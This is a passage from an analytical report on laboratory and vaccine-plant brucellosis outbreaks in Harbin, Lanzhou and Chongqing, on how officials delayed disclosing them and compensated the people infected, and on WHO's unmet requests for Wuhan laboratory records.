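*China Youth Daily*, a national newspaper, made the infections public 173 days after the first positive test. By then the province's education department had investigated, traced the disease to the goats and held the university responsible. The same report gave the source and scale of the outbreak, and the university confirmed all of this two days later.

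On 6 September the *People's Daily* asked why the university had not published the news sooner. Many students had not known of the infections, and the university said it had held the news back out of prudence, according to a summary by Li Wuyi, who worked in laboratory management at Zhejiang University. Brucellosis almost never spreads between people, so the patients posed little danger to the rest of the city. The stronger reason to publish was that a student with an aching knee, or another customer of the same farm, had reason to ask for a test.

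### The apology and the bill

At the press conference, the university's vice-president, Feng Xiao, apologised to the patients and their families. Liu Jingyang and Cao Jiyang (2011) reported in *东北农大就28名师生感染布鲁氏菌病事件致歉* that Feng accepted full legal responsibility and called the case a major teaching accident caused by breaking the rules. Each student would get 30,000 yuan in cash. Waived tuition and other subsidies brought the offer to about 61,000 yuan, then roughly $9,550.

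Seventeen students had signed by that day. The other ten wanted 340,000 yuan each, and some students asked for jobs in government-affiliated institutions. *Infected students in payout wrangle* (Cang and Zhou, 2011) quotes a university press officer who called some of the demands unacceptable. The hospital counted 25 of the 28 as cured, one as improving and two as still having fluid in their joints. But one student told *China Youth Daily* that he was in too much pain to walk.

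The dean and the Communist Party secretary of the veterinary school lost their posts. Shine reports that the provincial education department removed them, while Xinhua reports that the university did. The vice-president in charge of teaching had to write a self-criticism. According to Li's summary, punishments for other staff ranged from a mark on their record to demotion and loss of bonuses. As at the Beijing institute, those punished included fairly senior people, but in Harbin the punishments came before the public knew about the infections.

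### Where the rules failed

Nobody recognised the disease for the first six to ten weeks after Wang fell ill. The regulation was little help. It covers teaching as well as research, but the duty to report a worker's symptoms applies where a laboratory works with highly pathogenic microbes, and the teachers thought the goats were healthy. The researchers in Beijing had made a similar mistake when they thought their virus was dead.

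Doctors often miss brucellosis, even in people who handle the bacteria at work. Liu and colleagues compiled 11 cases of infection among technicians and cleaners in Chinese hospital laboratories between 2006 and 2016. They report the doctors' initial suspicion for nine of these cases. It was brucellosis in only one, and usually a fever of unknown origin.

It is harder to establish whether the university reported the infections to higher authorities on time. Brucellosis belongs to the same legal class of infectious disease as SARS, and hospitals have to report it, but none of the accounts gives the date when anyone told the health authorities. Officials seem to have known well before September, because an expert committee set a common course of treatment for all 28 patients, as Liu and colleagues describe, and the education department had completed its investigation by then. The university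 may have reported late, or the case may have gone mainly to education officials because everyone was calling it a teaching accident. No report of the case mentions a penalty for failing to report, whereas in 2004 the health ministry listed unreported fevers among the Beijing laboratory's faults.

The best-supported explanation for most of the delay is that reports to higher authorities didn't lead to publication. The university knew what the disease was in March, and provincial officials knew by early September at the latest, probably much sooner. They had established the number of infections, the cause and whom to punish, but the public learned of the infections from a newspaper. None of this broke the biosafety regulation, which has no rule about publication.

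On 18 October 2011 the education ministry responded by sending a notice on the safety of animal experiments to provincial education departments and the universities it runs. The notice ordered special inspections, staff training, emergency plans and proper quarantine of animals. These measures were a reasonable response to how the students got infected, but the notice contained nothing about telling other students, or anyone else, if it happened again.

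Reports can reach higher authorities quickly when someone at a university suspects a problem. In December 2017 a lecturer in Hunan province reported that an anthrax vaccine strain might have become dangerous again during an undergraduate experiment. County, city and provincial authorities promptly sent experts, who found that it had not. But this was a false alarm, and the lecturer had known from the start which microbe the experiment used.

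### Vaccine plants were only partly covered

The regulation applies to laboratories and defines their activities as research, teaching, testing, diagnosis and the like. It doesn't mention making vaccines. The agriculture ministry's 2008 notice requires BSL-3 conditions for growing *Brucella* and limits approved high-risk work to research, testing, diagnosis, storing strains and similar activities. These rules would cover a veterinary vaccine plant's testing laboratory but apparently not its production line, unless an official read "similar activities" very broadly.

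Separate biosafety requirements for vaccine production workshops appeared in June 2020. They cover workshops that use pathogens to make vaccines, without specifying whether the vaccines are for people or animals, and take many of their definitions from the national laboratory standard. Officials would have needed them less if the laboratory rules had already applied to production. Before then, a plant that released live bacteria from a production line could argue that the two-hour deadline didn't apply to it. That would have left only the hospitals' duty to report any brucellosis they diagnosed.

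## Lanzhou, 2019–2020: the vaccine-plant leak and its rising count

The Lanzhou Biopharmaceutical Plant, on the north-eastern edge of the capital of Gansu province, made two live *Brucella* vaccines for livestock, from strains S2 and A19. It belonged to China Animal Husbandry Industry, a state-owned company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Eight residential communities with more than 10,000 people were within 500 metres of the plant, according to *Fear of Brucellosis Outbreak Drains Holiday Cheer in Lanzhou* (2020), an early article by Caixin, the business magazine that did most of the independent reporting on the case.

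### Four weeks of expired disinfectant

To make a live vaccine, a plant multiplies weakened bacteria in fermentation tanks. Gas leaving the tanks carries fine droplets of the culture, so the plant has to sterilise the gas before releasing it. From 24 July to 20 August 2019, the Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant, and some of the bacteria survived. The prevailing south-easterly wind carried them to the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, less than 500 metres to the north, where people breathed them in. This is the city health commission's explanation, as summarised in *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis in Lanzhou after Brucella leakage* (2020), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

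The failure resembles the one at the Beijing virology institute, where staff also relied on a treatment without checking that it worked. A routine test of the exhaust for live bacteria should have caught the Lanzhou failure within days. Press summaries of the findings don't mention whether the plant did such tests or how long the disinfectant had been out of date.

The authorities never published which vaccine strain had escaped. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at China CDC, note this, although a table in their paper lists the strain as S2. Dhawan and colleagues name A19. Neither paper reports a laboratory result that identifies the strain. If the plant made both vaccines during those four weeks, both strains may have escaped.

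The strain matters because a genetic match between the plant's bacteria and a patient's would be the most direct proof of the source. Knowing the strain would also have helped doctors judge how ill people might become. Even without a match, the expired disinfectant, the wind direction and where the infected people had been make a strong case against the plant. The institute was the obvious alternative source because it handled animal pathogens. But infecting thousands of neighbours would have taken a very large quantity of bacteria, which is more likely to have come from a vaccine plant, where bacteria are grown in tanks, than from a research laboratory.

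Officials said the amount released was low, but press accounts of their findings give no measurement. Liu and colleagues also note that nobody published details of the patients' condition.

### Two students and some infected mice

The first people to fall ill seem to have been residents. Several told Caixin for *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020) that they had developed low fevers and joint pain around September 2019. One of them, a 40-year-old shopkeeper whom the magazine called Gao Hong, took cold remedies, which didn't help, and doctors later treated her for arthritis. As in Beijing and Harbin, patients saw doctors for weeks before anyone suspected the right disease.

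In mid-November a researcher at the institute found that some laboratory mice had *Brucella*, and two students working on the project tested positive on 28 November. The next day a postgraduate student heard from a colleague that "something serious" had happened, probably to do with the mice. More staff then tested positive, and by early December the news was circulating online.

The institute made its first announcement on 6 December. According to Caixin's *Brucellosis Outbreak Reported in Northwest China Veterinary Institute*, four of the 263 people tested had confirmed infections without obvious symptoms, and another 61 had antibodies. Two days earlier, the institute had stopped all animal experiments and organised blood tests for its whole staff. Wang Keju's *Brucellosis confirmed in 65 people from Lanzhou veterinary institute* (2019) reported on 6 December that the National Health Commission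 and China CDC had sent experts, so national authorities knew about the infections by then.

The disclosure was fairly prompt, only eight days after the first positive tests, though online rumours left the institute little choice. It is more impressive because the institute must have suspected that the leak was its own, at a time when everyone assumed the mice were to blame.

Lanzhou's health commission made the same assumption, which led to the first bad public advice. On 6 December it confirmed the infections and added that, because the institute had taken containment measures, the outbreak "should not pose a new threat to its neighboring communities". The commission couldn't have known this, because nobody had yet found the source. Many of the neighbours had breathed in the bacteria more than three months earlier.

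By noon on 7 December, the count had risen to 96 of 317. *Authorities unite to probe brucellosis outbreak* (Wang Xiaoyu, 2019) reports that the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which runs the institute, announced the next day that it was working with health authorities to find the source and would punish anyone responsible. Staff at the institute searched the whole building and were puzzled because many infected people had never had contact with animals.

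Thirteen people in Heilongjiang, a province in the far north-east, also tested positive, and all of them had worked at the institute in August. If they had left by September, that alone would point to an exposure in late summer rather than to mice found in November. It isn't clear how Heilongjiang found them. The national case-reporting network may have flagged a patient there, or the institute may have contacted people who had worked in its laboratories.

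The second group came from Lanzhou University, where 22 students and staff tested positive in December. Only six had been to the institute. Some of the other 16 may have caught *Brucella* from livestock or in their own laboratories, but these 16 cases were the first sign in the official figures that people could have been infected without entering the institute.

### The plant is named on 26 December

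The provincial health and agricultural authorities and the city government named the plant on 26 December. In a statement reported in *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions* (Wang Xiaodong, 2019), they gave the dates when the plant had used expired disinfectant and explained that contaminated exhaust had reached the institute. They counted 181 antibody-positive people at the institute, one of whom had symptoms, and the 22 at the university, for an official total of 203. That total did not include the 13 people in Heilongjiang.

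The public learned the source 28 days after the first positive tests. In Beijing, the health ministry took 71 days from the first positive test to confirm the source, although it had named the laboratory as a suspect within two days. The Lanzhou investigators had a harder problem, because the source was a different organisation in a different building, but they found it within a month. A joint investigation by the national health and agriculture authorities identified the source, according to South China Morning Post's *200 Chinese academics catch brucella infection from vaccine factory's pollution, investigators say*.

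The leak and its source were public in December 2019, but the authorities disclosed its scale much later. Later accounts often wrongly describe the leak itself as secret for a year. Even Caixin's *Bacteria Leak Has Thousands More Victims Than Previously Thought, Authorities Reveal* (2020) has the city's health authorities "belatedly" confirming the leak in September 2020.

| Public admission | Date | Days from first release (24 July 2019) | Days from first positive tests (28 November 2019) |
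|---|---|---|---|
| Event: 65 infections at the institute | 6 December 2019 | 135 | 8 |
| Source: the vaccine plant | 26 December 2019 | 155 | 28 |
| Scale: 203 people | 26 December 2019 | 155 | 28 |
| Scale: 3,245 people | 15 September 2020 | 419 | 292 |
| Scale: 10,528 people | 3 December 2020 | 498 | 371 |

Caixin reported that at the December briefing officials promised antibody tests for people living nearby but did not explain what risk they faced. A notice posted on 27 December at the gate of a community less than 100 metres from the plant advised residents to get a free test by 4 January. Eleven hospitals and clinics offered the tests. About 1,000 people came to them on New Year's Day, when the queue outside one hospital laboratory stretched for tens of metres.

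### More than 3,000 positives by the end of February

Caixin learned that by the end of February 2020, when the public count was still 203, Lanzhou had tested about 20,000 people and confirmed antibodies in more than 3,000. They included 213 people from the institute, eight from the plant, more than 2,500 residents of nearby neighbourhoods and more than 150 people from farther away.

The count stayed at 203 for another six and a half months. In March, the city government wrote an internal report on compensating the victims, according to people close to the local authorities. From 16 July, neighbourhood offices asked people who had tested positive to come in for another test, but none of the residents Caixin interviewed had received their results.

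Caixin published its investigation on Monday, 14 September. The next evening Lanzhou's health commission reported that it had tested 21,847 people. Of these, 4,646 tested positive in a first screening, and the provincial CDC confirmed 3,245 of them (Global Times' *More than 3,000 people test positive for Brucellosis in Lanzhou* (2020)). The figures ran up to the day Caixin's story appeared, so the commission evidently had them at hand.

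The official figures also support Caixin's. Caixin reported that about 20,000 people had been tested by the end of February and more than 3,000 were positive. In mid-September, the city reported 21,847 tested and 3,245 positive. So the city had done almost all of the testing, and found almost all of the positives, about 200 days before it told the public.

The city had some excuses for the delay. Covid-19 was spreading through China from January, which gave the health officials responsible for brucellosis a much larger problem. They may also have wanted to recheck the results, which would explain the summons in July. But the authorities had published provisional figures in December, when the count went from 65 to 96 in a day. Publishing another provisional figure in March would have taken very little work, and officials had time that month to write a report on compensation. Nobody has produced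 an order to withhold the number, and the delay may have been due as much to reluctance as to a decision, but residents had to wait for the number either way.

### From 203 to 10,528

After September the city tested far more people, and the count rose twice more. China Daily's *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (2020) reported the first increase, which officials announced at a press conference on 5 November. By then they had tested 97.5% of residents in the Yanchang Road district, where the plant stood. The last count, announced on 3 December, covered tests up to 30 November.

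Global Times gives the number of people tested in that final count as 68,671, while other sources give 68,571. The plant's owner, China Animal Husbandry, explains the lower figure in a notice to the stock exchange, *关于兰州布鲁氏菌抗体阳性事件补偿赔偿工作进展情况的公告* (2020). The city had done 79,357 tests, of which 10,786 were repeats, which leaves 68,571 people.

The last column of the table below shows the rate among people added since the previous count, assuming each count includes everyone in the one before.

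| Announced | People tested | Antibody-positive | Share positive | Share positive among people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | About 4,000 | 203 | 5.1% | – |
| 15 September 2020 | 21,847 | 3,245 | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| 5 November 2020 | 55,725 | 6,620 | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 December 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 | 15.4% | 30.4% |

Caixin's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020) gives the figure of about 4,000 for December. At the institute, 27% of the people tested were positive. If the other 3,300 or so people tested produced only the 22 cases at the university, fewer than 1% of them had antibodies. A careful reader of the December figures would have concluded that the leak had affected hardly anyone outside the institute. Tests of residents in January and February showed that this was wrong, so it mattered that nobody published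 the results.

The count therefore rose from 203 to 10,528 for two reasons. About 3,000 of the additional people came from results that the city mostly had by the end of February and didn't publish. The other 7,300 or so came from tests done after mid-September, so officials couldn't have withheld those results in the spring.

That doesn't entirely excuse the later increase. Between the end of February and mid-September, the city tested fewer than 2,000 more people, although it knew that roughly one in seven of those already tested was positive. In the seven weeks after Caixin's story, it tested about 34,000. The pandemic explains the slow testing in spring better than it does the slow testing in summer. Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) describes the wider testing as a response to Caixin's investigation. The timing supports this, though the July tests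 show that the city hadn't stopped testing altogether.

The 30.4% is the oddest number in the table. Officials said the final increase came from including workers, temporary residents and people who had since moved away. That explains why they tested more people, but not why the new group was three times as likely to test positive as the previous one. People who had worked near the plant in August 2019 may have breathed in more of the bacteria than the average resident. Those who had moved away probably came forward mostly if they felt ill or hoped for compensation. Some of the new positives may also have come from a backlog. The November count included only positives that the provincial CDC had confirmed, so some people the city had already tested by 5 November may have become official positives only afterwards.

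The count rose because officials tested more people and published more of the results. It is therefore poor evidence for the claim by Dhawan and colleagues that transmission continued for at least 12 months after the plant lost its licence. The city's report describes a single exposure over a short period, the workshop closed on 7 December 2019, and people almost never pass brucellosis to one another.

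The true number of people infected could well be higher than 10,528, because antibodies fade and many residents had their first test more than a year after the release. Of the 1,401 people who tested positive in the first screening and negative in the second, some probably had false positives, but others may have had a real infection that was becoming hard to detect. The count will also include some people who caught *Brucella* from sheep or milk, but probably not many, since Dhawan and colleagues cite surveys showing little brucellosis in Lanzhou between 2013 and 2018.

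### Positive but undiagnosed

Many reports described the 10,528 people who tested positive for antibodies as patients, although officials emphasised from the start that a positive test didn't make someone a patient. Officials said the escaped bacteria were a weakened vaccine strain in low concentration, which would do no harm and would leave the body within six months. They also said that people without symptoms didn't need treatment.

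Several doctors agreed, at least in part. Mao Xiaorong, an infectious-disease specialist who took part in the government's consultations for residents, told Caixin that the patients she had examined had mild symptoms and that some had overreacted psychologically, though she said she couldn't speak for all patients. She advised against treating people without symptoms because the antibiotics can harm the heart, liver and kidneys. A chief physician at Beijing's Ditan Hospital recommended observing such people for two to four weeks.

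This is sound advice for people who feel well, and most of those infected at the institute had no symptoms when they were tested. Giving 10,000 mostly healthy people six weeks of strong antibiotics would have done real harm.

The claim that a vaccine strain doesn't make people ill is much weaker. Liu and colleagues describe an outbreak in Tianzhu, a county in the same province, among animal-health workers who had vaccinated sheep with S2 in late 2016. Of the 206 workers, 51 had antibodies. Forty-eight of those 51 had fatigue and sweating, and five had swollen testicles. All of them improved greatly after four weeks to six months of treatment. Vives-Soto and colleagues summarise an accident at a vaccine factory in Gerona, Spain, where a ventilation failure spread a different vaccine strain. Of 28 workers with signs of recent infection, 22 were ill. The workers in both outbreaks either handled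 the vaccine or worked in the building where it was made, so they probably received larger doses than people living near the Lanzhou plant. But the Tianzhu outbreak was recent and nearby, and it involved one of the two strains that might have escaped, so Gansu's health officials had good reason to expect some illness.

A doctor at the Lanzhou No. 2 Hospital told Caixin that the hospital had admitted about 100 residents in late December, all with fairly severe symptoms. It recorded them as infected, based on antibody tests, but did not diagnose brucellosis. Caixin interviewed 40 residents who had tested positive. Nearly half still had symptoms a year after the leak, and only two had a formal diagnosis.

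National treatment standards from 2019 tell doctors to diagnose brucellosis from a patient's possible exposure, symptoms and laboratory tests. By January, a resident who lived next to the plant and had a fever, aching joints and a positive test had evidence of all three. Gao Hong tested positive on 5 January, after four months of illness. She got her diagnosis in early March, when a doctor told her she had missed the best time for treatment and that the disease had become chronic. By July she had difficulty walking without help.

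Residents suspected that doctors were avoiding the diagnosis. Brucellosis is hard to recognise, and hospitals were filling up with Covid-19 patients, so there are innocent explanations. Nobody has shown that officials told doctors what to write. Still, most doctors who saw these patients offered drugs for particular symptoms without giving a diagnosis. Patients who asked for antibiotics had to sign a form accepting the risk of side effects, which one of them resented because the plant had poisoned them.

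The number of people harmed by the delay is harder to estimate, but hundreds is a safer guess than the thousands who, Caixin wrote, had missed the period in which treatment works best. Caixin's 40 interviewees weren't a random sample, and people who are still in pain are more likely to talk to a reporter. Even if half of all the positives known in February had symptoms, the total would be about 1,600, and some of those people would have recovered without treatment. Several infectious-disease doctors told the magazine that patients very likely recover if treated within six months of infection. For someone infected in August, that period ended in February, while the city was collecting the results it didn't publish.

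Some infected people had their own reasons to keep quiet. Students at the veterinary institute worried about their careers, because industry rules bar people with a history of animal-borne disease from working as vets or with livestock. These rules also discourage anyone in the field from asking for a test.

### Payouts of about 7,500 yuan

The official count of 15 September came with a promise that compensation would begin in October. The company contributed an initial 10 million yuan on 24 September, and residents received the terms in October. Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory* describes the payments. People who had tested positive only in the first round would get 3,785 yuan. Those who had tested positive twice but whom experts judged to have suffered "no health damage" would get 7,571 yuan, about $1,100. People with more serious effects would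 have their medical costs paid and receive money for living expenses and lost income.

Residents complained that they didn't know who the experts were. The experts classified one woman as having no health damage even though she had been diagnosed with brucellosis and had tested positive several times. Anyone who signed gave up the right to claim more from the company later, which was a bad deal for someone with a disease that can return after treatment. By 5 November, only 337 people had signed.

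The company then improved the terms with a supplementary agreement on 24 November, which made the plant responsible for lifelong care and promised further payments if the leak turned out to have caused disability, death or other serious harm. By 2 December, 3,244 people had signed. They were to receive 24.17 million yuan in total, or about 7,450 each. Some still worried about how they would later prove that the leak had caused a bad knee.

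The company's compensation budget appears to have included almost nothing extra for people in the more serious groups. It had set aside 35 million yuan based on tests up to 10 October, and on 5 November it expected to need about 15 million more, bringing the total to about 50 million, according to 格隆匯's *中牧股份(600195.SH)披露蘭州布魯氏菌抗體陽性事件補償賠償工作進展情況* (2020), a financial news site's summary of a company notice. A month later the total was 80 million. Giving everyone the basic payment of 7,571 yuan would cost 50.1 million for the 6,620 people in the November count and 79.7 million for all 10,528 people who tested positive, close to the budgeted totals. A separate fund was to cover later testing and treatment.

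The university in Harbin had offered its infected students about eight times as much. Some difference is fair, because the students had diagnosed disease while most of the people in Lanzhou had only antibodies, but the university also had only 27 students to compensate.

Publicity cost the company far more than compensation did. On 15 September its shares fell by nearly 10%, cutting its market value by 1.68 billion yuan, about 21 times the eventual compensation budget. The city released its count only that evening, after trading had closed, so investors were reacting to Caixin's story. The plant's name and the cause of the leak had been public since December. The new facts were that more than 3,000 people had tested positive and that many were angry.

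### Eight people punished, one workshop closed

The city announced on 5 November 2020 that eight people at the company had been held responsible. Sixth Tone calls them executives and says they received serious warnings or other discipline, including removal from their posts. Global Times reports that some lost their jobs. The announcement, as reported, includes no fines, criminal charges or penalties for officials over the unpublished test results. The director of China CDC had resigned after the much smaller outbreak in Beijing.

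The plant stopped making *Brucella* vaccine on 7 December 2019. On 15 January 2020 the agriculture ministry revoked the plant's approvals for both S2 and A19 and cancelled seven others for products from the same workshop. According to company figures in 格隆匯's *中牧股份(600195.SH):蘭州廠的相關獸用疫苗產品批准文號被註銷及撤銷* (2020), these products brought in 1.62% of the plant's revenue in 2018 and sold at a loss. Closing the workshop cost the company almost nothing, and the rest of the plant kept producing.

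The National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020) lists the revoked licence, free treatment and lectures to reduce people's anxiety among the responses. It gives the count of 3,245 without mentioning that the previous public figure was 203.

The plant stayed in business by moving to a new site outside the city. The company's board had approved the site in November 2018, eight months before the leak, so the move wasn't originally a response to it. In December 2020 the company, China Animal Husbandry (中牧股份), announced in *关于兰州生物药厂通过生物安全三级防护标准验收的公告* (2020) that parts of the new site, including a workshop for foot-and-mouth vaccine, had passed an inspection against the BSL-3 standard for veterinary vaccine makers. It described the move as important for preventing biosafety risks. In July 2026 the agriculture ministry gave the plant temporary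 approval to make new foot-and-mouth vaccines, according to the company's *关于获得含南非1型的多价口蹄疫疫苗兽药产品批准文号批件的公告* (2026).

Much less has emerged about the victims. Some were planning a group lawsuit in December 2020, but no judgment or settlement seems to have become public. A lawyer had already warned students at the institute that a case would be difficult and bring little money. The authorities promised lifelong care, which ought to produce years of medical records on thousands of people exposed to a vaccine strain. Those records would be very useful to researchers, yet Dhawan and colleagues, writing in 2026, still complain about the lack of official clinical data. They report no deaths, but they consider the full extent of the outbreak unsettled because officials have published so little. The counts of 3,245 and 10,528 remain the last detailed figures, and no published report says how many of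 those people became chronically ill.

### Did the company cover up the leak?

Caixin wrote in November 2020, and again in December, that the company had initially covered up the leak. Neither article supports this with a date, a document or a witness, and the magazine's long investigation in September doesn't make the accusation. Other outlets used "cover-up" to refer to something else. Apple Daily's *More than 3,200 revealed to have contracted brucellosis in Gansu* (2020), from a Hong Kong newspaper that was fiercely critical of Beijing, has "cover-up allegations" in its headline, but the allegations concern the authorities' failure to update the count after December.

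The company could only have covered up the leak if it knew about it. It could have learned of the disinfectant problem in August 2019 by checking the expiry date. The official period ends on 20 August, but the published accounts don't explain why. If staff noticed the mistake and switched to fresh disinfectant, somebody at the plant knew that it had released four weeks of badly treated exhaust, three months before the first student tested positive. If the old supply ran out or the production run ended, perhaps nobody noticed.

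Sick workers could have been another warning. Eight people from the plant had tested positive by the end of February, but Caixin doesn't report how many the plant had tested or when. Eight is surprisingly few for the plant that caused the outbreak. The plant was venting the bacteria outdoors, so its neighbours may have breathed in more than its staff did. If so, the company might have had little evidence of a leak from its own staff to hide.

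The first clear sign that someone had reason to suspect the plant came on 7 December, when the workshop stopped production. That was one day after the institute's announcement and 19 days before the public heard about the plant. It isn't clear whether the company or the authorities ordered the halt, and it may have been a precaution while investigators looked at every possible source in the area. Nineteen days is a reasonable time to confirm such a suspicion. But the neighbours could have been warned before it was confirmed, and a few of them might then have been tested before Covid-19 filled the hospitals.

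The company issued its first notice to investors on 27 December, the day after officials named it, and titled the notice as an explanation of what the provincial health commission had posted online. A week later, factory officials still hadn't commented to Caixin. In its later filings, the company says it disclosed developments continuously. But the list of notices it cites as proof, repeated in China Animal Husbandry's notice of 5 November 2020, has no entries between 16 January and 16 September 2020, which covers the whole period in which the city withheld its results.

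The evidence shows that the company was negligent and told the public nothing until officials had done so, but not that it knew about the leak and hid it. A record from August 2019 of why the plant changed its disinfectant, or stopped using it, would probably settle that question, but neither the company nor the investigators have published one. The case against the city is better documented, because the test results from February can be compared with the count from September.

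## After Lanzhou, 2020–2026: Chongqing, the Wuhan records and new laws

On 16 December 2020, thirteen days after Lanzhou announced its final count, the CDC in Chongqing, a city in south-western China, received a report about another company that made live *Brucella* vaccines for livestock. The company used A19 and S2, the same two strains as the Lanzhou plant. A health check there had found antibodies in 15 of 23 workers. Investigators then tested all 140 employees and found antibodies in 61, none of whom had symptoms.

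The details come from *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* (2022), a journal article by Zhou, Huang and colleagues. They worked for the city's CDC, a district CDC and a military medical university, so this is an account of an official investigation from people close to it. They do not name the company.

### What the odds ratio means

Zhou and colleagues ran a case-control study. They compared the 61 employees who had antibodies with the other 79, who did not, and looked for differences in what the two groups had been exposed to.

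| Where they worked | With antibodies | Without | Share with antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workshop | 39 | 32 | 55% |
| Packaging workshop | 22 | 43 | 34% |
| Animal laboratory | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Of the 61 cases, 39 worked in the production workshop and 22 did not, so the odds were 1.77. Of the 79 controls, 32 worked there and 47 did not, so the odds were 0.68. The odds ratio is therefore 2.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.31 to 5.19. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

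About 55% of production workers had antibodies, against 32% of everyone else, so their risk of infection was about 1.7 times as high. The odds ratio of 2.60 is larger because odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when a condition is this common.

With the same method, packaging appears protective, with an odds ratio of 0.47, only because nearly all the other employees worked in production, where the risk was higher. Hardly anyone at the company had avoided both workshops. During the busy seasons it sent managers, drivers, cleaners and electricians to help on the production line, and in November 2020 office staff helped to pack vaccine. Only the four people in the animal laboratory had never worked in either workshop. None of them had antibodies, which is suggestive, but four people are too few to show what the infection rate would have been without exposure.

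The infection rates are more informative than the odds ratio. A third of packaging staff had antibodies, so the bacteria were reaching people who didn't grow them. Investigators found traces of *Brucella* DNA in 59 of 67 samples from the production areas.

They also found many ways for the bacteria to spread. Workers opened and prepared the bacteria by hand, without an enclosure, and filled bottles without protective covers. People entered and left separately ventilated areas through the same passage, carrying contaminated air with them. Some workers took off their goggles when they fogged up, and several packed vaccine without masks or gloves. The company disinfected the packaging room with ozone but had never verified that this worked, much as the Beijing virologists had never verified their detergents. National biosafety requirements for vaccine workshops had appeared only six months earlier.

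Zhou and colleagues write that the company brought in untrained workers because orders were rising, but they don't explain why orders rose. The Lanzhou plant had stopped making the same two vaccines a year before, so some of its customers may have moved to Chongqing, though nobody has shown that they did.

### Positive tests since 2015

The company began making *Brucella* vaccine in 2015 and had high-risk employees tested every year. Between 2015 and 2020 it collected 160 test results, of which 101 (63%) were positive. The same worker could test positive in several years, so these figures count tests, not people. They may also include the check in December 2020. If so, the earlier results would be 86 positives out of 137, also 63%.

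So the result that started the investigation, 15 out of 23 (65%), was normal for this company, but this time somebody reported it to the city's CDC. Zhou and colleagues don't explain who reported it or why it was reported that year. The most obvious possible reason is the publicity about Lanzhou, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

It isn't clear whether the company broke any rule by not raising the alarm earlier, or whether it kept the earlier results from the authorities. Under the national criteria the investigators used, someone with antibodies but no symptoms is a "recessive infector", not a case of brucellosis, so the outbreak had 61 infections and no confirmed cases. And the 2004 regulation apparently didn't cover production lines, so a company could have followed the rules while its staff tested positive year after year.

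Managers may also have regarded antibodies as a normal result of working with a live vaccine. That view has some support, since workers at a Spanish vaccine plant had antibodies without disease. But such a high rate meant that live bacteria were regularly getting into people, and the next leak might involve a larger dose or someone more vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues credit "timely detection" for limiting the outbreak, but their evidence fits much better with their acknowledgment that the company had been finding infected workers for several years and had not controlled the risk well.

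Their reassurance about the neighbours also needs some caution. The company filtered its exhaust and sterilised its waste water with steam, so the risk to neighbours was probably much lower than in Lanzhou. However, two of the 12 samples taken outside the production areas contained *Brucella* DNA. Investigators looked for other patients in local hospital records and the disease-reporting system, but if none of 61 infected employees fell ill, infection was unlikely to have put many neighbours in hospital. Blood tests on about a hundred neighbours would have been a far better check, and Zhou and colleagues report none.

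### Disclosure in a scientific journal

The article came out on 26 October 2022, 679 days after the report reached the city's CDC. It appears to be the first public account, since Zhou and colleagues cite no earlier announcement. But they don't name the company, so a brief local notice would be hard to match to their account.

The article is more useful scientifically than anything the authorities published about Lanzhou. It gives the vaccine strains, the infection rate in each building and the steps at which bacteria probably escaped. Another vaccine maker could use it to find the same faults in its own workshop, and a doctor could learn from it that a vaccine worker with a fever needs a *Brucella* test. It also reports an embarrassing figure, 101 positive tests, which the authors could easily have left out.

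It was much less useful to people near the plant. A neighbour, a former employee or a customer would have needed to read an English-language journal on infectious disease and then guess which company was involved. Zhou and colleagues' employers include the CDC of Rongchang, a district of Chongqing, which narrows the guess. The event and its scale became public, but the source was only partly disclosed. The authorities stopped production immediately and disinfected the site, and agricultural officials organised experts to assess whether the company could make vaccine safely. Zhou and colleagues mention no penalties, and without the company's name outsiders can't easily check whether there were any.

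Symptomless infections confined to a workforce may not justify a citywide warning, but a short notice in December 2020 naming the company would have been easy to issue and would have let anyone living nearby ask for a test.

### What WHO asked for in Wuhan

Wuhan has laboratories that study coronaviruses, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so people still dispute whether Covid-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. The dispute over records is much better documented than the origin.

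In 2021 WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 scientists. Its final report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), lists what WHO requested from China.

| Request | What WHO had received by June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Staff health records, safety audits and records of any breaches at the Institute of Virology and the Wuhan CDC | Spoken assurances from the institute that staff followed proper procedures |
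| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | None of them |
| Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them | Genetic data from market samples, released in 2023, but not the details it wanted |

WHO had also asked for further investigations and for interviews with laboratory staff. China refused. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but did not physically inspect the institute's safety arrangements.

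Chinese scientists did share a great deal about the virus itself. The first full genome was public on 11 January 2020, which allowed other countries to develop tests. Several Chinese institutions gave presentations to the panel, and researchers reported no infections in 43,850 blood-bank samples taken in Wuhan before December 2019. The gap is mainly in records of what particular laboratories, markets and farms did.

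The market data show that officials may withhold evidence of an animal origin as well as evidence of a laboratory leak. China CDC took the samples in January 2020 but released the additional genetic data only in 2023, while preparing a paper for publication. The panel learned of the data only after foreign researchers had analysed them. The data included DNA from animals that can catch the virus, found in the same stalls where swabs had tested positive. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* described this as further evidence that animals at the market may have infected people.

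China's government published its fullest answer in a white paper in April 2025. According to the panel, the government considered China's part of the search finished and attributed the outbreak to frozen goods from abroad. The panel disagreed on both points. It wanted further work in China and had seen no new evidence for the frozen-goods theory. China proposed similar investigations in other countries where scientists had worked on coronaviruses, instead of opening the Wuhan laboratories to an inquiry.

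The United States and Germany also withheld information. WHO asked the United States for the data behind its intelligence assessments and did not get them, and Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. These refusals matter less than China's for judging laboratory safety. An intelligence service may be protecting an informant, and its information is second-hand, whereas staff health records from the Wuhan laboratories would be direct evidence.

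### The origin is still open

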